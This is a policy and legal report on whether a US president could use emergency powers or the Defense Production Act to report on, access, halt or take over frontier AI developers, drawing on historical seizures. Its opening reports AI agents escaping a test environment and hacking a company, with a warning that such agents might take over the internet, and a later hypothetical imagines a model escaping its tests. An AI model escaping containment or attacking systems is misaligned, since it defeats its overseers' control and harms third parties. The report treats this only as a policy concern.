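# Whether the US government would use emergency powers to control AGI, and what Congress could do

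## What are emergency powers, and who can use them?

Emergency powers are authorities that a government's executive may use only in a crisis, or more freely in one. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University that tracks these powers, says they are meant to strengthen the executive temporarily when events move too fast for Congress. In the United States, the president holds nearly all federal emergency powers.

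A president might use emergency powers on the companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Events in 2026 made this easier to imagine. In July, OpenAI, one of those companies, discovered that a swarm of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked a private company. Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, wrote in September that a similar swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. President Donald Trump called such fears a hoax. He added that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026).

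On December 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders declared in the Senate that AI was a national emergency. This changed no law, because only the president can formally declare a national emergency under the National Emergencies Act (NEA) (Gioino 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). The NEA is the 1976 law that governs how a president declares, renews and ends national emergencies.

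### Where the powers come from

The US Constitution has no general emergency clause like France's. Its closest equivalent lets the government suspend habeas corpus, a prisoner's right to have a court review their detention, during a rebellion or invasion. The Congressional Research Service (2004), which does nonpartisan research for Congress, found no other provision for suspending any part of the Constitution in an emergency. According to a later edition of the same study (2007), the Constitution's drafters paid little attention to emergency powers as such in 1787, even though the Continental Congress had passed a series of emergency measures to fight the Revolutionary War.

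Nearly everything a president can do in an emergency rests on statutes, in which Congress decided beforehand what the president may do and under what conditions. Presidents have also sometimes claimed emergency authority directly from the Constitution. Courts can review whether an order stays within what the statutes allow. So whether Trump has the tremendous power he claims over AI companies depends on those statutes.

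### The National Emergencies Act, step by step

Before 1976, a president could declare an emergency and leave it in place indefinitely. Four old emergencies were still in force in 1973 (Little 2025). Congress responded by passing the National Emergencies Act (NEA), which ended, as of September 1978, the powers based on the old declarations and set a procedure for new declarations. The U.S. Code's *National Emergencies* (2018) gives the procedure in full.

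The president begins by declaring a national emergency in a proclamation or executive order. The act does not define an emergency, and the president does not need Congress's approval first. The president must send the declaration to Congress immediately and publish it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.

Declaring an emergency does not by itself let anyone use emergency powers. The president must first name the statutes that he or his officials will act under, either in the declaration or in a later published order. For example, three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, George W. Bush declared an emergency and listed nine sections of the laws on the armed forces and the Coast Guard. A president who later wants to use a power that isn't on the list has to publish an addition.

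A recent order shows how quickly a president can use emergency powers without a vote in Congress. On August 26, 2026, Trump declared an emergency over foreign-made equipment in the electricity grid (White House, *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System*, 2026). He cited the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law that lets the president, after declaring an emergency, block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. The order bans new purchases from suppliers tied to certain foreign governments if the energy secretary finds that they pose an undue risk. The ban covers deals begun after the day he signed the order, although the Federal Register did not publish it until August 31. The secretary may also require owners to disconnect or remove equipment they installed years ago.

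During an emergency, the president must report its cost to Congress for each six-month period. The emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a renewal notice in the 90 days before. The notice can be brief. When Trump renewed the post-9/11 emergency in September 2026, for the 25th year in a row, he explained that "the terrorist threat continues", according to Truthout's *Trump Renews Post-9/11 National Emergency for 25th Year in a Row*.

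The president can also end an emergency by proclamation, and Congress can end one by enacting a joint resolution. Each house is supposed to meet every six months to consider a vote on whether the emergency should continue, and the act puts resolutions to end one on a fast track. A committee has 15 calendar days to report the resolution, and the full house then has three days to vote, unless that house decides otherwise. The Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act* (2025) explains that these rules allow a simple majority to reach a final vote, which matters most in the Senate, where a minority can otherwise hold up a bill indefinitely.

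Congress can pass a joint resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it, and that president is usually the one who wanted the emergency.

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let the two houses of Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which takes a simple majority in each house and does not go to the president. This was a legislative veto, a provision that lets Congress, or part of it, block an executive action by its own vote. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) describes how Congress used such provisions to keep the executive branch in line with congressional wishes.

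The Supreme Court ended that in 1983 with *INS v. Chadha*, a case about an immigration law that let either house overturn the attorney general's decision to let someone stay in the country. The Court held that such a vote changes people's legal rights and is therefore lawmaking, which Congress can do only by passing a measure through both houses and presenting it to the president. The same reasoning applied to the NEA's concurrent resolution, so in 1985 Congress amended the act to require a joint resolution.

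Congress now needs two-thirds of each chamber, rather than a majority, to end an emergency that the president wants to keep. If every member votes, that means 290 votes instead of 218 in the House and 67 instead of 51 in the Senate. The Niskanen Center's *There's bipartisan consensus on reforming the national emergency system* concludes that Congress's adjustments after *Chadha* shifted power significantly to the executive. Congress ended the Covid-19 emergency by joint resolution in April 2023, but President Joe Biden signed the resolution, so no override was needed.

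### How many powers, and how many emergencies

The Brennan Center has identified 137 statutory powers that may become available when the president declares a national emergency, and another 13 that become available only when Congress declares one. One of the 150 allows the government to waive rules on dumping garbage at sea, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* mentions, while others would let a president take over domestic communications or seize Americans' bank accounts.

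Each statute has its own conditions, so declaring an emergency does not give the president all 137 powers at once. IEEPA, for instance, covers only threats that come wholly or substantially from outside the United States, so it would be hard to apply to a model that an American company trains in an American data center.

The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists 91 emergencies that presidents had declared by June 24, 2026. Presidents had declared or renewed about 47 of them in the previous twelve months. The grid order in August brings the number in force to about 48, which matches The Preamble's figure. The exact number depends on how one treats a few emergencies that no president has formally ended or renewed. The oldest emergency still in force dates from November 14, 1979, when Jimmy Carter blocked Iranian government property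 during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but Trump renewed the emergency in November 2025.

Most of the emergencies on the list, like Carter's, rest on IEEPA and support sanctions against foreign governments, companies or individuals. In *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, Goitein (2025) counted only five declarations before 2019 that did not use IEEPA, all in response to sudden events such as the 9/11 attacks and Hurricane Katrina. An emergency aimed at an American company's own research would have few precedents on the list.

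### Powers that need no declaration

A president may not need to declare an emergency to act against a company, because Congress has also given the executive standing powers for "national defense". The law that comes up most often for AI is the Defense Production Act (DPA), which dates from 1950 and lets the president direct private industry for national defense. The Center for American Progress' *The White House*, a survey of what presidents could do about AI under existing law, lists the DPA separately from "emergency powers" such as IEEPA.

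Agencies also sometimes claim sweeping authority under their ordinary statutes. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped evictions, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued vaccination rules for workplaces. The Heritage Foundation's *The Constitution and Emergencies* distinguishes these actions from the use of true emergency powers because the agencies claimed that their statutes already gave them the authority.

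The NEA's limited safeguards apply only to powers that depend on a declaration. A DPA order does not expire under the NEA after a year, and members of Congress cannot use the fast track against it. A president could reasonably prefer the standing power for that reason alone. Presidents also combine the two kinds of power. The Brennan Center lists five DPA determinations of April 20, 2026 as expansions of the energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025.

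State governors also have emergency powers. Many state laws define a disaster broadly enough to include any "man-made" event that threatens life or property, according to the Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*. After declaring a disaster, a governor can often suspend regulations, restrict movement and commandeer private property. Cato worries that states wrote these laws with floods and fires in mind, and that a governor could apply them to AI before anyone has agreed on limits.

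### AGI and four degrees of control

Unlike AGI, which is defined by its abilities, *transformative AI* is defined by its effects. It is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not anyone calls it AGI. A system that was superb at breaking into computers and mediocre at everything else would not be AGI, but a president might still regard it as an emergency.

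The companies in question are *frontier developers*, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models. To train a model, a company runs huge amounts of data through many specialized chips, often for months, and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers. These numbers, called *model weights*, make up the finished model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run it. A frontier developer differs from a steel mill because its most valuable asset is a set of files, which a thief or a government can copy while the company keeps using the original.

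Suppose a frontier developer is two months into a training run. An employee tells the White House that early versions of the model have already escaped their test environments, and that the finished system may be far more dangerous than the swarm of July 2026. The company's managers have seen the same results, but they think the risk is manageable and want to continue. The president has no independent way to tell who is right.

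The mildest response is **reporting**. The president orders the company to disclose what it is training, how much computing power it is using, what its safety tests have found and how it protects the model's weights. The company still runs the training, but it also runs the tests, so officials learn only what it has looked for and chosen to report accurately.

If the reports are inconclusive, the president may want **compelled access**, in which government specialists test the model, read the internal logs and question the engineers, whether or not the company agrees. This gives the president a second opinion, but it also exposes the company's most valuable secrets to more people. The company still has the right to continue training.

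A **halt** removes that right. The president orders the company to stop the training run and perhaps not to use the versions it has already saved. The restriction on saved versions matters if the half-trained model can already do damage, because stopping the training does not make it safe. The company keeps the weights and can resume training once the order lapses. Its competitors can keep training unless the order covers them too, so a halt that starts with one company may soon extend to others.

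The last degree is **takeover**, in which the government takes possession of the weights, the data center or the whole project, and decides whether to lock the model away, destroy it or finish training it for its own purposes. Copying the weights would be easier than running the project, which requires engineers who understand it and who can resign.

To get any of these four things, the president needs a statute that authorizes the particular order against the particular company. A national emergency declaration alone would not be enough.

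Under the NEA, ending the emergency would also affect the four differently. The president would have to stop using the powers that came with the emergency, so a halt that rested on the declaration would end too. But ending the emergency would not undo actions the government had already taken. If officials had already copied the weights, a vote by Congress to end the emergency, even over a veto, would not by itself get them back.

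## How have presidents used these powers in past crises?

In both world wars presidents took over private companies, and in 1917 Woodrow Wilson took over nearly the whole railroad industry on two days' notice. Presidents could cite statutes for these takeovers, the government paid the owners, and the existing managers usually kept their jobs. Since the Korean War, presidents have relied much more on contracts, subsidies and financial sanctions.

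### Railroads and telephones in the First World War

The railroads could not cope with war traffic in 1917. Suppliers could not get their materials loaded and shipped, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. The companies tried to coordinate voluntarily, but the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated them, told Congress that this could never be enough. The commission suggested two remedies, according to *Financial History* (2024): Congress could suspend most antitrust law so that the companies could run their lines as one system, or the government could take possession of the lines.

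Wilson took possession of the railroads using a power that Congress had written into an army spending bill in August 1916, before the United States entered the war. It let the president, "in time of war", take control of any transportation system to move troops and supplies, or for other purposes connected with the emergency. Wilson signed the order on December 26, 1917, and it took effect at noon on December 28. The order covered the tracks, trains, terminals, warehouses, sleeping cars and the telegraph lines that the railroads used (Wilson, 1917).

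Little changed for most railroad workers at first. Wilson put his treasury secretary, William McAdoo, in charge and allowed him to work through the companies' own boards, officers and employees. They were to carry on as usual, in their companies' names, until McAdoo ordered otherwise. There was probably no other practical way to run the system, because it had about 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers, according to the encyclopedia article *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*.

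Three months later, the Federal Control Act (U.S. Congress, 1918) let the president guarantee each company a yearly payment of up to its average operating income for the three years to June 1917. An owner who thought the offer too low could go to a board of referees and then to the Court of Claims. The act also created a $500 million fund to run the system and made knowingly interfering with federal control a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

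The act required federal control to end within 21 months of a presidential proclamation that the parties had exchanged ratifications of the peace treaty. This limit was weaker than it looks, because the Senate never approved the Treaty of Versailles and the 21 months had not begun when Congress itself ended federal control. Under the *Transportation Act of 1920*, the companies got their railroads back on March 1, 1920. Martorelli (2024) judges the 26 months of federal control reasonably successful but controversial.

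The government also took over the telegraph and telephone companies, in July 1918. The trigger seems to have been pressing disputes over wages and the employees' right to organize, which a news report of the time mentions (*Approves Wire Control Bill*, Utah Digital Newspapers). Congress passed a joint resolution that let the president take any telegraph, telephone, cable or radio system for the rest of the war if he thought it necessary for national security. Six days later, Wilson issued a proclamation handing the telegraph and telephone systems to the postmaster general, Albert Burleson (White House, 1918). He added the undersea cables on November 2, nine days before the armistice.

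Burleson did not want to give them back. On November 29, with the fighting over, he drafted a statement for Wilson urging Congress to continue government control and buy the companies. In the draft, *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems* (1918), he made arguments unrelated to the war: that the other principal nations all ran their own telephone systems, and that competing American companies sometimes had three or four lines of poles along the same road.

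Congress was not persuaded and resolved to return the wires, which went back to their owners at midnight on July 31, according to another contemporary report, Utah Digital Newspapers' *Tonight Sees End of Government Control of Telegraph and Telephone Lines*. Telegraph rates rose by about 20 percent in March 1919, and Burleson's management drew sharp criticism. Clarence Mackay, head of the Postal Telegraph company, said it could cut its rates by 20 percent and still make a profit.

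The cable companies had sued, but the government returned the cables and the revenue from them before the Supreme Court decided *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson* (1919). The Court therefore declared the case moot and did not rule on whether the takeover was lawful.

### Montgomery Ward and the plant seizures of the Second World War

Franklin Roosevelt mostly seized individual plants, usually because of strikes. After a coal strike in 1943, Congress passed the War Labor Disputes Act, which let the president take over any plant, mine or facility "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of things useful to the war. He first had to find that a labor dispute had interrupted work at the facility and that the interruption would unduly delay the war effort. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) counts more than four dozen wartime seizures of companies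 in labor disputes.

That is a small number compared with the number of disputes. The National War Labor Board, which settled them, handled about 362,000 disputes and wage cases between January 1942 and October 1944. It sent only 31 to the president, according to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945). The board could not enforce its orders in court. The main threat behind them was seizure, and employers and unions nearly always complied before it was used.

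Sewell Avery, who detested unions, ran Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and department store company with some 30 million customers. When the union contract at his Chicago operations ran out in December 1943, he refused to renew it, then defied the National War Labor Board's order to extend it. The workers struck on April 12, 1944. Roosevelt told both sides to comply with the board. The union went back to work, but Avery still refused, and on April 25 the president ordered the secretary of commerce to take over the Chicago properties. *Executive Order 9438* (Roosevelt, 1944) required the government to leave within 60 days of finding that the plants were running as efficiently as before the dispute.

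Two days later soldiers carried Avery out of his office, and a photograph of it made front pages across the country. About 60 percent of Americans told Gallup that the seizure was a mistake. The seizure also didn't work very well, since Avery could still manage most of the company's affairs by telephone. The government left in less than two weeks.

The government seized Ward's properties again in December, after a strike at the company's Detroit stores. This time the army took over properties in nine cities. Roosevelt said in his *Statement on the Seizure of Montgomery Ward Co. Properties* that the company could not set aside wartime policy just because Avery disliked the government's procedure for labor disputes.

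The government asked a court to confirm that the seizure was lawful. The case depended largely on whether "production" included distribution, because Ward's made less than 2 percent of the goods it sold. In *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co.* (1945), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois consulted several dictionaries, found none that defined production to include distribution, and ruled against the government. The Seventh Circuit reversed, using a definition from an earlier labor law in which Congress had counted handling and transporting goods as part of producing them. The government returned the stores at 11:59 p.m. on October 18, 1945, the day before it filed its response in the Supreme Court. The justices then vacated the appeals court's ruling because the case was moot.

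So Avery, like the cable companies, got his property back without a Supreme Court ruling on whether the seizure was legal.

Ward's Hummer factory in Illinois was much easier to seize because it made carburetors, propellers and gun mounts for military aircraft, which was plainly production. Roosevelt took it in May 1944 and cited the statute by section in the White House's *Executive Order 9443*, which he had not done for the Chicago stores. The army still held the factory in January 1945.

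Harry Truman continued the practice, seizing 28 industrial properties in labor disputes between April 1945 and August 1946, some of them entire industries, such as the railroads and the meat packers, according to the Independent Institute. He also seized the steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, after the statute had lapsed, and the Supreme Court ruled against him.

In all of these cases the government wanted work to continue, whether that meant keeping trains running or getting strikers back to their machines. A president who ordered a halt to an AI training run would want work to stop, which also has some precedent. In October 1942 the War Production Board ordered most gold mines to close, but it did so to free miners and equipment for more useful metals, not because it thought gold was dangerous.

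### The Manhattan Project and the atomic monopoly

People who imagine a government AGI project most often compare it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. That project began out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. The army, under General Leslie Groves, ran it mainly through contracts with private companies, which did much of the work.

The chemical company DuPont, which built the plutonium plants, was reluctant. It took a call from Roosevelt to convince its president, says the Atomic Heritage Foundation. People had called DuPont a merchant of death for its profits in the First World War, and it did not want to hear that again. According to a history published by OSTI, the Energy Department's information office, the government agreed to cover all of DuPont's costs and pay a fixed fee of one dollar. The government got any patents, and DuPont said that it would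 leave the atomic weapons business after the war. (It came back in 1950 to build a plant for the hydrogen bomb, for another dollar, as TIME's *How to Make a Buck* reported.)

The project cost about $1.89 billion through 1945, or about $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. Most of it went to the factories:

| Part of the project | Cost through 1945 | Share of total |
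| --- | --- | --- |
| Oak Ridge (uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium production) | $390 million | 21% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Everything else | $237 million | 13% |

The Los Alamos laboratory accounted for a small part of the cost of building the atomic bomb. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed it, stressed to Congress in 1945 how much industry had contributed. The nuclear history blog Restricted Data suggests that one could think of the bomb project as industrial production more than scientific research.

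The few congressional leaders who knew about the Manhattan Project hid its funding in appropriations bills and told other members not to ask about it, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. When Truman, then a senator, looked into the unexplained spending, the secretary of war persuaded him to drop it. Most of the more than 120,000 people who worked on the project did not know what it was for. Two people interviewed for Scientific American's *What Was the Manhattan Project?* doubt that anyone could keep such a project secret today.

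After World War II, the government did not want anyone else to own nuclear technology. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put it under a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission became the exclusive owner of all facilities that could produce significant quantities of fissionable material, the uranium or plutonium used in bombs, and the owner of all such material in the United States. Sixty days after the act took effect, it became a crime to possess any of this material without the commission's permission. Moving uranium ore after it had been mined also required a license.

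Congress exempted research facilities that the commission thought could not produce enough material for a weapon within a reasonable time. It also told the commission to distribute material for independent research, but never enough for one applicant to build a bomb. Similarly, the government might take over data centers above a certain level of computing power and leave smaller ones alone.

In section 11 of the *Act of August 1, 1946*, Congress also barred patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or atomic weapons. It revoked existing patents on such inventions and promised to compensate their owners.

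None of this was an emergency power. Congress passed the act a year after the war ended and set no expiry date for the monopoly. In the opening section, Congress acknowledged that nobody could yet tell how atomic energy would affect society, and that any law on it would need revising. It revised the law eight years later with the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which introduced commercial licenses. The later text in the U.S. Code's *42 USC 2061* shows that the government's exclusive ownership no longer extends to licensed plants. Private companies could not own the nuclear fuel until 1964.

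### Freezing Iran's money

On November 4, 1979, Iranian militants took the staff of the American embassy in Tehran hostage. Ten days later, President Jimmy Carter heard that Iran planned to withdraw its money from American banks, and he declared a national emergency the same day. He was the first president to use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which became law in 1977.

Carter blocked the property of the Iranian government and its central bank wherever Americans controlled it, including in American banks' branches abroad. This froze about $12 billion. The banks holding the money complied, so the government did not need to send troops.

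The freeze was useful as a bargaining chip. In January 1981 the United States agreed to release most of the assets, about $8 billion went into an escrow account, and Iran let the hostages go.

The freeze is a better model for a halt than the wartime seizures, because it stopped people from doing something and worked within hours. But IEEPA requires a foreign interest, which was obvious in this case because the American banks were holding Iran's money.

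### Ventilators, missiles and gasoline

The DPA descends from the War Powers Acts of 1941 and 1942, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing*. Congress wrote it for the Korean War. It lets the government put its orders ahead of a company's other orders and offer loans, purchase commitments and other help.

Donald Trump used the first of these in the COVID-19 pandemic. In March 2020, hospitals feared running out of ventilators. General Motors was already preparing to make them with a small manufacturer, Ventec, but its talks with the government had stalled. On March 27, Trump directed the health secretary to use the DPA to make General Motors accept and prioritize federal ventilator contracts. The resulting contract, on April 8, was for 30,000 ventilators at $489.4 million, or about $16,300 each. The companies delivered them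 by the end of August, as the contract required.

It's unclear how much the order achieved. General Motors had started work before Trump signed it, and the government paid the company in full. The order may have sped up the last few days of negotiation, or it may have been mostly symbolic.

The government obtained COVID-19 vaccines mainly by paying companies for them. In July 2020 it agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for the first 100 million doses of a vaccine that regulators had not yet approved, and in August it promised Moderna about $1.5 billion for another 100 million. It also used DPA priority ratings in the vaccine program, which required suppliers of scarce materials to fill those orders before others. It did not seize any laboratories. The companies had the scientists to develop a vaccine, the government had the money to pay for it, and both wanted it to succeed.

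President Joe Biden extended Defense Production Act (DPA) support to the manufacture of essential medicines months after the COVID-19 emergency ended. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and less regulation, objected that this was central planning under the guise of national defense.

Trump has used the act twice more in 2026 for problems that have little to do with AI. In June, he authorized the defense secretary to make voluntary agreements with weapons manufacturers under the DPA. The United States may have used up more than half its stock of four critical munitions in the war with Iran, according to an estimate quoted in CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The agreements let competitors discuss shared supply problems with some protection from antitrust law, much like the remedy that Wilson passed over in 1917. Days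 before Trump authorized them, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had called the munitions crisis "a manufactured story", so an administration can evidently use the act without admitting that there is a crisis.

In October, Trump announced that he would spend $150 million under the DPA to increase gasoline and diesel production and lower fuel prices. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that experts were skeptical it would help. A few days earlier, Grabow (2026) had argued in *The Defense Production Act*, a Cato Institute essay, that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a way to subsidize industries they favor.

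### How long the controls lasted

Government control often lasted longer than the crisis that had justified it:

| Measure | Crisis ended | Control ended | Time between |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Telegraphs and telephones | November 1918 | July 1919 | almost 9 months |
| Railroads | November 1918 | March 1920 | almost 16 months |
| Montgomery Ward (second seizure) | September 1945 | October 1945 | about 6 weeks |
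| Public monopoly on nuclear plants | September 1945 | 1954 | about 9 years |
| Iran emergency | January 1981 | still in force | over 45 years |
| General Motors ventilator order | April 2023 | about August 2020 | ended first |

Some of these delays are more worrying than others. A government can't return two million railroad workers to private employers overnight, and Congress needed time to decide how to regulate the railroad companies afterwards. Carter's emergency has outlived the hostage crisis mainly because later presidents found it convenient for other sanctions on Iran. The ventilator order ended when General Motors had delivered the ventilators. An advantage of contracts is that they specify what the government will receive, which makes it clear when the order is complete.

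AGI would be a harder case than any of these. The danger from a bomb program or a strike ends, or at least changes, at some recognizable point. If a president took over an AI project because its model was dangerous, the model would still be dangerous a year later, and other companies would probably be closer to building their own. Officials could truthfully say every year that the reason for control still applied.

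### Is AGI like the atomic bomb?

The Manhattan Project is a weaker precedent for AGI than its fame suggests. The government started it, paid for it and was the only customer. By 1946 the government already owned the major plants, so a public monopoly took little from anyone. Private companies are building AGI with their investors' money, and they sell their models to people and businesses around the world. A law like the Atomic Energy Act would take away their main business. DuPont accepted a fee of one dollar for its work on the project and was glad to leave, but it is hard to imagine OpenAI or Anthropic doing the same.

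AI also differs from plutonium in how a government can physically control it. Plutonium is hard to make and can't be copied, so whoever owns the reactors controls the supply. A government could similarly find and occupy the large data centers that train frontier models. But once training is finished, the weights can be copied and kept anywhere.

The railroads may be the better comparison for an AI company. They were a working private industry with millions of customers, and the government needed the people who ran them. Wilson took legal control, put one official in charge and left the staff in place. This would be the obvious way to take over an AI company without destroying it, but it would work only if the engineers stayed.

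Paying the owners would also be difficult. The 1918 formula was based on three years of past income, which is reasonable for a railroad but nearly useless for a company whose investors are paying for what it might earn after building AGI. Congress did let the president negotiate a different amount if "undeveloped or abnormal conditions" made a railroad's past earnings a plainly unfair guide. The government would have to use that kind of exception for any frontier developer, and the bill could be enormous.

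The biggest difference may be legal. Wilson's railroad power existed only in wartime, and Roosevelt's statute covered only strikes and similar disputes that held up the war effort. A president who wanted to take over an AI company in peacetime could use neither, and would have to start with the laws presidents use now, such as the DPA.

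## What could the Defense Production Act force an AI company to do?

The government could almost certainly use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to force an AI company to share information about its models. It could probably also force the company to sell it a service the company already sells to other customers. The act is a much weaker basis for halting a training run, and it no longer lets the government take over a company. Most of the act will expire on December 11, 2026 unless Congress extends it.

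Three of the act's original seven titles remain, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). Title I lets the president make companies fill government orders first and ration goods and services. Title III lets the president lend and spend money to increase production. Title VII includes the act's definitions, its expiry date and the power to demand information from companies. By mid-1953 Congress had let the other four titles lapse, including Title II, which allowed the president to requisition private property.

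### What counts as national defense

The president can use Title I whenever he thinks it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". The act's definition of national defense covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, emergency preparedness, the protection of critical infrastructure and some aid to foreign countries. Presidents have used the act both to build more missiles and to speed up deliveries of baby formula. Grabow complains of an "ever-expanding definition", although Congress wrote much of the expansion into the act itself.

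AGI would easily fit this definition. The armed forces already use AI models, and a swarm of agents that could break into power grids would threaten critical infrastructure. The opening findings of U.S. Congress' *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (1950) also list "man-caused disasters" among the things that American industry must be able to respond to. An AI company fighting an order would do better to dispute the order's demands than to argue that AGI has nothing to do with national defense.

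The president doesn't need to declare an emergency to use Title I. In the U.S. Code's *Priority in contracts and orders*, Congress told agencies to write rules for using it "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions". A pending House bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would require a declared emergency or disaster, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

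### Title I: priority orders and rationing

The first power in Title I lets the president require a company to perform a government contract before its other contracts. He can also require the company to accept that contract if he finds the company capable of performing it. For an AI company, this could mean that its servers process the Pentagon's requests before anyone else's. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, notes that the government regularly uses this power for defense purchases, including software, and that its legality is well established.

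The second power is allocation, a form of rationing. The president can decide who gets materials, services and facilities, how much they get and on what conditions, whenever he thinks national defense requires it. During the Korean War, the government used this power to divide aluminum, copper and other metals between military and civilian factories.

Presidents have barely used allocation since then, so courts have had little chance to set its limits. James Baker, a former chief judge of the appeals court for the armed forces, described its wording as the sort that "executive branch lawyers sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

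Congress added "services" to the allocation power in 1991. Before that, the president could allocate only materials and facilities. The change matters for AI because most customers of a frontier developer never receive the model. They send requests to the company's computers and get answers back, which looks like a service.

To control how a material is generally distributed in the civilian market, the president must also find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government can't otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the normal market. The Congressional Research Service describes this finding as a condition for using Title I at all, but the act requires it only for controls on civilian distribution.

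The finding can be very short. In March 2020, Donald Trump made it for protective equipment and ventilators in a single sentence, and let the health secretary add other supplies later. Trump could easily make the same finding for AI chips, which are scarce in the ordinary sense. The finding would be harder to make for a finished model, because a company can copy its weights at almost no cost. But the law requires the finding only for a "material", so the president may not need it if access to a model is a service.

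Title I has firm limits. The president can't use it to impose contracts of employment, so he could order an AI company to do a job but not order a particular engineer to stay and do it. He can't use the act to control wages or prices unless Congress first agrees. Only the president, or a cabinet-level official he chooses, can require a private company to help with chemical or biological weapons. The act has no similar rule for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, the two uses that Anthropic has tried to rule out.

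Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order can be fined up to $10,000, imprisoned for up to a year, or both. A frontier developer could easily afford the fine, but its chief executive might comply to avoid prison. The government can also ask a court to order the company to comply, and a company that defied the court would face much larger penalties.

### Title III: loans and purchases

Title III can't force a company to do anything. It lets the president offer loans, loan guarantees, purchase commitments and subsidies to companies that expand the supply of something national defense needs. Trump relied on this kind of help when he used the act for fuel in October 2026. He found that limited financing, slow permitting and other obstacles kept the industry from supplying enough in time, according to The Straits Times' *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production,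 refining*.

A declared emergency makes it easier for the president to spend this money. Normally he has to make several findings first, and purchases or subsidies of more than $50 million for one shortfall need an act of Congress. In March 2020, Trump waived many of these requirements for medical supplies for as long as the COVID-19 emergency lasted.

A president could use Title III to bargain with an AI company, though the company could refuse. He might offer to pay for a data center that is hard for foreign spies to break into if the company let government specialists test the models trained there. The offer could be large, since the Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA money for fiscal year 2027, though mainly for things like minerals, chemicals and munitions.

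### Reporting: the Biden order

In October 2023, President Joe Biden used Title VII of the DPA to require reports from companies that were training, or planned to train, the most powerful AI models. The requirement was part of Executive Order 14110, on AI safety. Until the Commerce Department set its own threshold, the order generally covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which was more than any known model had used at the time.

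The companies had to report their training plans, how they protected the training from theft and sabotage, who held the model weights, and how the weights were secured. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous.

Republicans called Biden's use of the act to collect information from AI companies overreach. The best legal objection is that Congress gave the president the power to collect information so that he could carry out the rest of the act, and Biden was not planning to ration AI or buy more of it. He mostly wanted to know whether the models were dangerous, which is closer to what a safety regulator does.

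But Title VII also covers studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The government would struggle to judge that for AI without knowing which companies have the strongest models, what the models can do and whether a foreign government could steal them. This seems like the better argument for most of what Biden asked for, though it is weaker for test results that concern only risks to the public.

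No court settled the question, because Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The revocation did not change the statute, so a president could bring back the reporting rules with a new order, without a vote in Congress, as long as Title VII is in force. Rozenshtein thinks Biden's order makes it harder for an AI company to argue that the DPA doesn't cover AI at all. But the order is a limited precedent, because requiring a report is very different from requiring a company to hand over or change a product.

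### Compelled access: the same model or a new one?

Rozenshtein wrote his analysis in February 2026, after the Pentagon threatened to use the DPA against Anthropic. Anthropic's contract barred the military from using its model, Claude, for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Rozenshtein distinguishes two demands the government might make. It could demand the same model without those contract limits, or it could demand that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the model's own safeguards against such uses.

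The distinction matters because it is unclear whether the DPA can force a company to make something it doesn't already make. Some agencies, including the Federal Emergency Management Agency, think it can. Baker thinks Congress would have had to say so clearly, and it didn't. The Commerce Department's rules partly support him, since they normally let a company reject an order for an item it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform.

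If the government wants to change only the contract, it can argue that it is asking for an existing product, since the model's weights and abilities would stay the same. The rules normally let a company turn away a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale, but the Commerce Department, which answers to the president, can direct otherwise. The government could also rely on its allocation power, since the president may allocate services "upon such conditions" as he chooses.

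Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of what it sells. It doesn't offer unrestricted Claude to anyone, so that would be a new product. Rozenshtein thinks both sides have a serious argument, but that the breadth of the allocation power favors the government.

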